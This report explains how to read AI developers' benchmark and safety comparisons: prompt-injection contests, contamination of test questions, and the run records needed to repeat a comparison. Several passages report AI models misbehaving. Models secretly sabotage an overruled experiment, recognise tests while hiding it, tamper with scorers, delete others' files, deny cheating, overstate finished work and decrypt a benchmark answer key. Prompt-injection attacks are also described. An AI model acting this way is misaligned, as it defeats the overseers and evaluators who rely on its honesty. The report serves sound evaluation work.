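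A developer may also have trained its model on situations like those in its test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training older Claude models on cases that resembled a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. A competitor's model hasn't had this training, so the test will tend to favour the developer's own model. Anthropic states that, except where marked, its alignment tests of Opus 5 did not reuse the prompts, tools or detailed scenarios from training. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders can't verify it.

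Anthropic measures alignment partly by how well a model follows Claude's constitution, the company's own statement of how Claude should behave. Other companies never trained their models to follow it, so a low score for one of those models could mean it was trained to follow different rules rather than that it is more dangerous.

The model that judges the answers can also be biased. In Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, the judge is a Claude model. If it is biased toward Claude's writing style, Claude would have an advantage over other companies' models, though this matters less when the table compares only Claude models. Sometimes an ordinary program can replace the judge, as in Anthropic's browser tests, where a program checks whether an attack had its intended effect. When a test needs a judge model, the developer could have a competitor's model regrade a sample of the answers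 and publish how often the two judges disagreed.

Some models recognise that they are being tested much more often than others. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in a fictional research job. Each model learned that it had objected to an experiment and that its managers were going ahead anyway. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did so once, and the other ten models never did. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. No model from outside Google did so more than twice.

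If Gemini was playing along with what it took to be a game, the result would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real work. It interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and 4 of the 8 in which it didn't, which is too small a difference to show whether it was playing along. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Opus 5 voiced fewer suspicions than its predecessors, and Anthropic could not explain why. When the company examined the model's internal activity, it found cases in which Opus 5 was aware of a grader but didn't say so.

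Two of the five researchers in the Lynch study work at Anthropic, and the lead author did the work on an Anthropic fellowship, so a headline that Google's model sabotages research and Claude doesn't would have suited the company. Lynch and colleagues warned against reading the results that way. They had refined the scenario by trying it on a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and other models might fail in a different version. Twenty runs are also too few to rank the models. By their error-bar method, a model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%. They did avoid having a Claude model judge Claude's behavior by using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge.

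Finally, customers use models through products whose filters can erase a difference between models or create one. Anthropic measured this effect in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attacks on each. The table shows how many scenarios had at least one successful attack when the models reasoned before acting.

| Model | Without safeguards | With Anthropic's strongest safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
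| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

Mythos 5 looks nearly eight times as easy to trick as Sonnet 5 when both are tested without safeguards, but the two are level when both have them. A company that tested its own product with filters on and a competitor's model with filters off could therefore make its product look much safer, even if the two would score the same under equal conditions.

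Filters can also make a system's behavior worse. Anthropic found that Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 handling blocked requests behaved slightly worse on some measures of alignment than Opus 5 alone. The company still considered the combination safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing harm.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a partial remedy by each running their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external filters relaxed. Both published their findings that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

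Neither company's models did better on every measure. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following their developers' instructions over conflicting ones from users, but were easier to jailbreak (talk out of their safety training) than o3 and o4-mini. On OpenAI's factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, so they made few false statements but weren't very useful. Anthropic found that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with misuse.

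Some of these results deserve more trust than others. Anthropic had no commercial reason to invent its finding that o3, a competitor's model, did as well as Claude or better. Its finding that GPT-4o helped with misuse more readily could be just as accurate, but a sceptic would want someone else to confirm it.

Both companies cautioned against treating the results as an exact ranking. Each knew its own models far better than the other's, which could bias the results either way. A test that a company built around the known faults of its own models will tend to reveal those faults and miss different ones in a competitor's models. But a tester who doesn't know how a model is meant to receive its tools may mistake the model's confusion for misbehaviour. The two companies also designed, ran and graded the tests themselves, with no outsider to settle disagreements.

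### A contest with 464 attackers

Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the prompt-injection test in Anthropic's launch post for Opus 4.5, has since organised a larger comparison in which several competing developers took part. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this comparison, a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models through text hidden in material such as emails, code and web pages.

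The contest had 41 scenarios. In one, the attacker tries to get an assistant that sorts a user's email to mark an important deadline as read. An attempt succeeded only if the model took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2%. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fits Anthropic's claim at launch that Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to trick.

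To make the comparison fairer, the organisers hid the models' names from participants and shuffled the order in which the models appeared. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, software checked whether the model had taken the harmful action, so the result didn't rest on an AI judge's opinion alone.

The exact percentages are less reliable. Participants chose which models to attack, and a small number of skilled people strongly influenced the results, though most models faced a similar number of attackers (130 to 160). The rates also count practice attempts that participants never submitted for judging. Successes made up 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions, four times the published rate.

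The organisers also stopped most of the models from reasoning before they answered, but allowed it for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came last. It is not known whether this hurt Gemini's result. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, reasoning cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in a browser.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sponsored the contest together with several developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped to design the scenarios. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper with British and American government researchers, but nobody from Google did. OpenAI and Meta had every reason to object if the rules favoured Anthropic, which lessens the suspicion raised by Anthropic's model coming first and Google's coming last. A test that several competitors have agreed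 on is more credible than one that any of them wrote alone.

Gray Swan also gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, which the developer could use to strengthen later models. That is good for users, but it could give participants an advantage on future tests of the same kind.

### Anthropic's eightfold lead

The most striking safety comparison in the Opus 5 card came from one such test. Gray Swan, the British and American government institutes, Anthropic and other developers built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked against several models. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5. The chance was 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43.9% against the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. Even an attacker with only one try had a 3.1% chance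 against GPT-5.6 Sol, which is higher than the chance against Opus 5 with 15 tries.

One difference in the test conditions worked against Anthropic. Its models ran without extra safeguards, but it tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some. Anthropic also warned that some of the attacks may have been tailored to Gemini 3.1 Pro, because that model was a target in the contest that supplied them. Opus 5 didn't exist yet, so nobody could have designed an attack for it. A new model will usually have this advantage over an older one on a fixed set of attacks.

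Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't have that weakness, because both models came out after the contest. But it rests on only 28 scenarios. If each counts equally, Opus 5's 2.0% could come from a single scenario in which the attacker succeeds about half the time. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap, and Opus 5 was probably the more resistant model in July 2026.

But 2.0% is a poor estimate of the danger to a customer. Anthropic let Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had practised on earlier models in the same scenarios, make 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It broke Opus 5 in 13 of them, or 4 with an extra filter. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would rarely get so many attempts or know the target so well. Still, the comparison with competitors covers only the easier kind of attack, so readers can't tell from the card whether Opus 5 would keep its lead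 against an attacker that adapts.

Even Anthropic's own models rank differently from one test to another. Mythos 5 was harder to trick than Sonnet 5 on the 28-scenario benchmark (2.6% against 5.9%) but far easier to trick in the browser. No single one of these tests can therefore support a claim as broad as "most resistant to prompt injection".

### Do outside rankings agree?

In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing its own results for many developers' models in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats at ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. The test has 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one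 scenario, an agent whose job was to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among the leaders is uncertain, but the gap between it and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large to be due to chance.

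The tracker gives some support to OpenAI's September claim that GPT-6 Astra was the world's most aligned model. Astra's successor cheated least, and attackers were less likely to get help with chemical weapons from it than from Gemini 4 Neon (1.4% against 5.7%). But OpenAI's claim covered all of alignment, and cheating and misuse are only parts of it.

The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. In July it described Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far, and found attempts to get round filters and network restrictions, or to enter services illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored inside the company. Gray Swan's figure of 14.1% doesn't necessarily contradict this, because its scenarios give the agent an opportunity to cheat, which ordinary work mostly doesn't, and it counts many kinds of cheating that Anthropic's figure leaves out. But a buyer who saw only the 0.01% would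 overestimate how well Opus 5 behaves when a shortcut is available.

The ranking on prompt injection is different again. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in the tracker, while 15 attempts were enough to break Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's claim to lead every competitor therefore applied to July, and buyers shouldn't assume it held in December. A very low attack success rate may not last either. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor advertises its benchmark as the only one known to have broken Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a product to sell, but attackers do keep finding methods that earlier tests didn't include.

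Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to AI developers, and on its company page, *Research-First AI Security*, it advertises that the world's leading labs trust it. It credits Meta on the cheating benchmark and is working with Nvidia on 12 more. Nvidia's poor result on prompt injection suggests that Gray Swan doesn't favor its partners, but a firm that depends on a few large customers for income is not fully independent of them.

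Rankings from organisations with different funding are therefore valuable. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help from four models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for under $300. Gray Swan's cheating test and FAR.AI's misuse test measure different things, but both rank OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Google and xAI.

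A developer can be safer than its rivals and still be unsafe. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that five leading models tested by AISI all cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most denied it when asked. In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) described another British evaluation, in which agents from the two highest-ranked companies took unauthorised actions online.

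### Do the cards match what users see?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that developers describe their models as better aligned than the models seem in daily use. Greenblatt mostly complains about mundane failures. The models oversell their work, play down problems and declare a task finished when it isn't, especially when the result is hard to check. A standard test with a clear right answer will rarely catch these failures.

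The Opus 5 card contains some evidence for Greenblatt's view. Before publication, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many of its internal discussions and asked whether the draft section on alignment was a fair summary. Mythos 5 judged the section honest and often self-critical, but found that it understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them, a behavior close to what Greenblatt describes.

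Anthropic revised the section and published the criticism, which partly answers the charge that developers gloss over such problems in model cards. The company also disclosed that, in training, Opus 5 had surprisingly often stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. But Anthropic asked its own model to review its own document, and that can't replace a review by an outsider with the same access. Even the best-aligned model on the market could have all the faults on Greenblatt's list.

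### When one company's safeguards depend on another's

Developers also use comparisons between models to choose safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 4.8, because it judged the new model no riskier than Mythos 5 in this respect. European rules allow lighter testing of a model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier one.

Some companies make their commitments depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs its models' most dangerous capabilities, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the decision publicly and conclude that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more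 protective than the other developer's. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy contained a similar exception.

The case for such clauses is that attackers can go elsewhere. If someone can get help from Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, strict filters on a second, equally capable model prevent less harm and still inconvenience legitimate users. But a company invoking the clause has to judge its competitor's safeguards, and it gains commercially by judging them weak. Suppose Northgate, the maker of the invented model Heron, tests Southmoor's Kestrel with the filters off, concludes that Southmoor has no real protection, and loosens Heron's safeguards. Southmoor can then cite Heron to justify loosening Kestrel's, although neither company started out with weak safeguards.

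FAR.AI draws the opposite conclusion from the same weakness, and published its ranking with a proposed minimum standard for safeguards. At least one developer already uses each defence in the standard. If attackers go to the least protected model, bringing that model up to the standard should prevent more harm than letting other developers weaken their safeguards to match it.

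## How can test questions be kept out of training?

A test is contaminated when its questions, answers or close copies of them appear in a model's training data or in what the model can look up during the test. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, and matched settings and careful error bars will not reveal this. Test-makers can reduce contamination by keeping questions secret, writing new ones or using problems that nobody has solved yet, but public questions tend to lose their value within a year or two.

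### How the questions get in

Most contamination is probably accidental. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, including pages where people have posted and discussed test questions. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists this route and several less obvious ones. Someone may reword the questions, so that a search for the original text no longer finds them. A model may learn from the output of another model that had memorised the test, in which case its developer never handles the questions. Developers also train on what users type, so a researcher who runs a private test through a chatbot may be adding the questions to future training data. Training data can also contain tasks nearly identical to those in the test. In CIFAR-100, an old image-recognition benchmark, 10% of the test images had near-duplicates in the training set.

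A team can fit a model to a test without training on any of its questions. If the team repeatedly tests the model, adjusts the training and keeps whatever raises the score, the model gradually adapts to that test. The same can happen across a whole field when everyone tunes against one public benchmark for years.

Exposure to test questions during training can raise a model's score substantially. Leech and colleagues cite an experiment in which the score of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 74.4% to 89.0% after a single exposure to the test.

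A model with web access can also find answers during the test. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about information that is hard to find online. *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, a page of notes on Anthropic's findings, describes 11 questions that the model answered in an unintended way. For nine of them, it found answers that had leaked onto public pages. For the other two, it guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, then found and decrypted the answer key. One of these took 40.5 million tokens. In an account reposted in *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that nobody had documented such a case before.

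Unintended solutions occurred on 0.87% of the questions when several agents worked together and 0.24% with one agent, so test settings can also affect contamination. Eleven answers add less than a point to the score, too little to change most rankings. But test-makers can no longer assume that encrypting an answer key will keep a model from reading it.

### When one model has seen more than the other

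Even if every developer trains on the web, contamination cancels out in a comparison only if every model has memorised about the same amount of the test.

Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the tasks without help and has memorised the solutions to a share *c*, spread evenly over easy and hard tasks. Memorisation raises the score only on tasks the model would otherwise have failed, so the score is a + c(1 − a).

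The invented models Heron and Kestrel scored 62% and 58% on the Mend benchmark's public tasks, but 54% and 56% on its private ones. If the private scores reflect their true abilities, memorising 17% of the public tasks would raise Heron's public score to about 62%, and memorising 5% would raise Kestrel's to about 58%. Kestrel would then appear 4 points worse than Heron despite being 2 points better.

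Equal contamination would have kept the models in the same order but narrowed the gap between their scores. If two models had each memorised half the tasks, a true lead of 10 points would look like a lead of 5.

The new model in a launch table is likely to be more contaminated than its competitors because its training data is usually more recent. The longer a test has been public, the more copies and discussions of it end up in training data.

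### Searching for traces

Developers can search their training data for long strings of words that also appear in a test, then remove the matching documents. This misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders can't repeat the search without the data. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a page of notes on Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also filters out copies of test images, but some leakage is inevitable.

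Test-makers can put a marker, a unique string of characters, in every test file so that developers can exclude any document that contains it. Leech and colleagues suggest reusing the exact marker from an older benchmark, BIG-Bench, so that developers who already filter for it need to do nothing new. But people who discuss a question on a forum will rarely copy the marker too, and the method works only if developers choose to filter.

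Outsiders can instead question the model about the test. A model that recites an unusual passage word for word has almost certainly trained on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a large set of such probes. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks based on past repairs to public Python projects, and a model solves a task if its code passes hidden tests. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description and the correct fix, and allowed it 15 turns to find out what another model had memorised. A judge model rated how much specific information the other model revealed, and a further judge checked in the strongest cases that GPT-5 hadn't disclosed too much itself.

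All three models examined, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, had memorised at least some material. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini recited details of the task and the exact change to the code. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. However, a model may have memorised a solution that the probe fails to elicit, so a clean result doesn't prove that the model never saw the test. OpenAI also published examples instead of a rate for each model, so readers can't tell which model's score benefited most.

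A tester can also look for memorised material in the model's solutions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each SWE-bench solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that it came from memory. This method can miss a memorised idea that the model has written in its own way, and can wrongly flag a simple fix that any good programmer would write. Endor Labs, a security company, found cheating in 38 of 200 results when it tested Claude Fable 5 on writing secure code. Nearly all of these cases involved memorised fixes, which prompt instructions cannot prevent.

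### Why OpenAI gave up on two coding tests

Memorisation was a bigger problem on SWE-bench Verified because many of its hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. A programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail the tests, while a model that remembered the original fix would know the name.

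GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required an option that the description hadn't explicitly asked for, and the model's reasoning identified roughly which later version of the software had introduced that option.

The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without having seen the fix, a model that had seen none of the fixes could score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. At that point, a model could pull ahead of its competitors just by remembering more. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same.

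OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its probes had found fewer and milder cases of memorisation. It later audited that benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The best model's 80.3% is suspiciously high, because a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%. The best model must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. This doesn't prove memorisation, because some tests accepted incomplete fixes. Human reviewers found lax tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, nearly enough to account for the extra 10 points.

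The audit may explain why OpenAI left SWE-bench Pro out of its table for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to omit it, because GPT-5.6 Sol had trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on that test. But OpenAI published its method and counts, and five engineers had independently reviewed each suspect task, so its criticism of the benchmark deserves to be taken seriously.

### New questions of the same kind

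Testers can also write new questions that closely resemble the old ones and check whether a model scores lower on them. GSM1k is one such set of questions, modeled on GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Leech and colleagues observe that models generally do substantially worse on new versions of existing benchmarks.

A lower score on the new questions isn't proof of contamination, because they may be harder. Comparing the drops of several models helps, since harder questions should affect similar models by similar amounts. Heron fell by 8 points between Mend's public and private tasks and Kestrel by only 2, which makes Heron's public score more suspicious. But with 50 private tasks, the standard error of Heron's drop is about 8.6 points, so the drop could easily be chance. A parallel test needs hundreds of questions to detect modest contamination.

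Some testers avoid reusing questions by writing a new set for each round. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes First Proof, which gave AI models ten mathematical problems they had not seen before. The best model in that round scored 6 out of 10. Ten questions are too few to separate models of similar ability, and the problems stop being new once the organisers publish them.

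### FrontierMath: who can see the answers?

A held-out test set protects a comparison only if the developers can't see it. Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, did not meet this condition at first. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the problems and solutions. Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it.

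OpenAI had by then announced a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on a holdout set, which was still in development. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

The holdout solved part of the problem. When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, the main set, but only 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, the hardest set, it could see the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 problems, and neither for the other 20. The Tier 4 holdout is much stronger because a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them or train its model on similar ones.

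Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models' scores on the two kinds of problem and published the older model's results in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and problem set | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI holds the solutions out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro both did better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see. Epoch AI found "no evidence of over-fitting" for GPT-5.2 Pro and reported that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's score differences was statistically significant.

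This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from access. The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could hide some contamination on the others. On Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, because only 53 solutions are held out. A stronger check would compare these gaps with those of Anthropic's or Google's models, whose developers have no access to the private problems.

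FrontierMath's answers also needed correcting. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said in a May 2026 notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 42% of the problems had errors. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems, removed 12, and released the corrected version on June 12. Scores rose for all models, while the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

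Wrong answers in a secret key can at least help to detect contamination. A model that works through a problem correctly should disagree with a faulty key, so a model that repeatedly gives the key's wrong answers may have seen it. (It may also have made the same mistake as the problem's author.)

OpenAI's access can't explain most of GPT-6 Astra's later score of 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4. Astra missed only one of that tier's 41 private problems. The correction removed seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out ones remain, and Astra solved nearly all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36 of the 41 problems, or 87.8%. OpenAI's access could still have contributed to Astra's four-problem lead, but without separate results for the held-out problems, the lead is weak evidence of contamination.

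Held-out questions are also useless to readers if developers report results only on the public ones. SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks, of which 858 are held out, according to the website Devtake. When OpenAI adopted the benchmark, it reported results from the public part.

### Questions without known answers

Questions written after a model's training data ends are a good defence against contamination, as long as the answers are new too. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

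Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. A computer checks each proof, so the organisers don't need an answer key. In the first run, five models each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none.

Publishing the questions does no harm at first, but once people publish solutions, models can learn them in training. Epoch AI reports that 17 of the problems have since been solved. As of October 29, no model it had tested had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, so none should have learned those solutions in training. When newer models arrive, Epoch AI can exclude every problem solved before the latest cutoff among the models and compare them all on the rest.

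That keeps the comparison fair but makes the test smaller and harder, since the easier problems will tend to drop out first. It also relies on developers stating their cutoffs correctly. A company could solve a problem privately and train its next model on the unpublished proof, and the published cutoff wouldn't reveal this.

### Blind tests and promises

An evaluator who keeps test questions private still has to show them to the model. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the questions could end up in later training data. The evaluator can ask for a no-retention agreement, in which the developer promises to delete the questions and answers and never train on them. This is a sensible minimum, though an outsider can't easily verify the deletion. The evaluator can also use each question only once, or run the model on computers the developer doesn't control.

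In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a government programme for blind tests. Outside experts contribute original datasets, and developers volunteer models to be tested on them but don't see the data. NIST scores every model the same way and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

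AITE can't yet settle an argument between leading developers. It began with results for one model and only three tests, on quantum devices, human genetics and events in videos. NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists an "Example Model 1", with an error of 0.27 on the quantum test and a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.30. Most launch tables give less information about uncertainty, but this result is of little use to someone buying coding software. NIST plans to expand in four phases to hundreds of tests, at a pace that depends on its capacity and the number of participants. It warns against assuming that a model will do equally well on other tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away.

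Developers can set up a similar barrier internally by separating the people who train a model from those who test it. At Northgate, for example, the testers could keep a set of tasks like Mend's to themselves, run them once on the finished version of Heron and publish the result, whatever it was. This would prevent the training team from repeatedly tuning the model to the test. But outsiders would have to trust that the separation was real, and Northgate's managers would still want a good score for the launch.

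### How much should a reader take off a score?

Some model cards give readers enough information to adjust roughly for contamination. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported that the model still improved on SWE-bench however strictly it filtered out solutions that looked memorised. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro because it couldn't resolve its concerns about contamination, according to *Section 6*, another page of the same notes. The Fable 5.1 card gives a training cutoff of June 2026 and includes the blocklist that Anthropic used for Humanity's Last Exam. However, the filtering still relied on one Claude model to judge another's work.

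There is no standard amount to subtract from a public score. If a card includes a score on held-out questions, the reader should use that instead, with a wider margin of error if the held-out set is small. If the card identifies suspicious tasks, the reader should remove them for every model, even models that show no sign of having memorised them. Anthropic did this in its SWE-bench analysis.

Suppose an auditor flags 15 of Mend's 100 public tasks because at least one model's solution looks memorised. Heron passed 14 of these and Kestrel passed 10. On the remaining 85 tasks, each model passed 48, or 56%, so Heron's 4-point lead disappears. If the auditor removed the flagged tasks only from Heron's results, Heron would fall behind Kestrel's unadjusted 58%. That comparison would be unfair, because auditors mostly flag tasks that a model has passed, which makes the remaining tasks look harder.

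If the card contains neither kind of information, the age of the test is the best remaining clue. When a model has newer training data than its competitor, a small lead on questions that have been public for years is weak evidence of greater ability. A lead on questions written after both models' training cutoffs is stronger evidence, provided neither model could look up the answers during the test.

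## What must be published before an outsider can repeat a comparison?

To repeat a comparison, an outsider needs the software that ran the test, a detailed record of each model's run, and access to both models. Developers rarely publish enough for this. In a June 2026 audit of public test results, 96.5% of entries lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun.

### What a shared harness does

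Many developers test models in their own harness, but anyone can download a shared harness and run every model through the same steps. Widely used shared harnesses include the evaluation harness from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, HELM from Stanford University, and Inspect from the UK's AISI.

All three harnesses work roughly the same way. The harness loads a task, which contains the questions, the correct answers and the scoring rules. It turns each question into a prompt, sometimes with worked examples, and sends it to the model with the chosen settings. If the model is working as an agent, the harness also runs its tool calls and returns the results until the model finishes or reaches a limit. A scorer marks each answer by comparing it with the correct one, running a program or using a judge model. The harness then averages the marks and writes a log.

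*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes all three log formats, which differ in how much they contain. EleutherAI's harness writes a file of scores and settings for each run, but saving the individual answers, which go in a separate file, is optional. HELM splits each run across several files, including one for the prompts and answers and another for the score on each question.

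Inspect writes one log per task, which according to UK AISI's *Log Files* includes the model, the settings, every question with its answer and score, the tokens used and any errors. If a tester later corrects a score, for example because of a bug in the grader, Inspect keeps the original score and can record who made the change and why. By default, it saves the raw exchanges with the model's provider only for the first few calls and any that fail, so a tester who wants all of them has to change a setting.

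The record has to name the harness even for simple questions. Batzner and colleagues note that Meta's older LLaMA 65B model scored 63.7% on MMLU in one harness and 48.8% in another. The name of a metric can be ambiguous too. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Two programs calculated the same total error for Llama-2-7B, but one averaged it over tokens and reported a perplexity of 5.47, while the other averaged it over words and reported 8.79.

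### What a run record must contain

A full record would contain the following for each model in the comparison.

| What to record | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and the service it ran on | Developers update models under the same name, and the same model can answer differently on another company's servers |
| Date of the run | It helps to establish which version was live and what the model could find online |
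| Version of the benchmark and the tasks used | Two versions can differ greatly in difficulty |
| Full prompts, including any worked examples | Wording and examples affect scores |
| Reasoning effort and sampling settings | These change how the model answers |
| Tools and internet access | A model with web access may find the answer |
| Limits on tokens, time and attempts | A tight limit turns slow successes into failures |
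| Harness version and scoring code, including any judge model | The same answer can pass one grader and fail another |
| Crashes, timeouts, refusals and retries | Leaving these out can raise the score |
| Every answer, with its score | Others can check the marking without running the model again |

A developer that copied a competitor's score can't fill in most of these rows itself, but it can at least link to the original record if there is one.

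The last two rows matter because an average score can hide a broken test. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own tests and found refusals and faulty tool use, which can make a model look less capable than it is.

Batzner and colleagues found similar problems when they reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results with HELM's published records question by question. On one reasoning test, the published answers from Pythia, an older open model, were blank and scored zero, but the model gave real answers in the rerun. On another test, the two runs used different questions because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the data. Someone who saw only the average scores might have attributed these differences to chance.

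### One blank field

Suppose Northgate publishes this record for its invented model Heron on the Mend benchmark.

| Field | Northgate's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | heron-2026-10-20 |
| Date | 5 November 2026 |
| Tasks | Mend, 100 public tasks |
| Harness | Northgate harness 3.1 |
| Effort and attempts | Highest effort, one attempt |
| Token limit | 200,000 per task |
| Crashed runs | *(blank)* |
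| Score | 62% |
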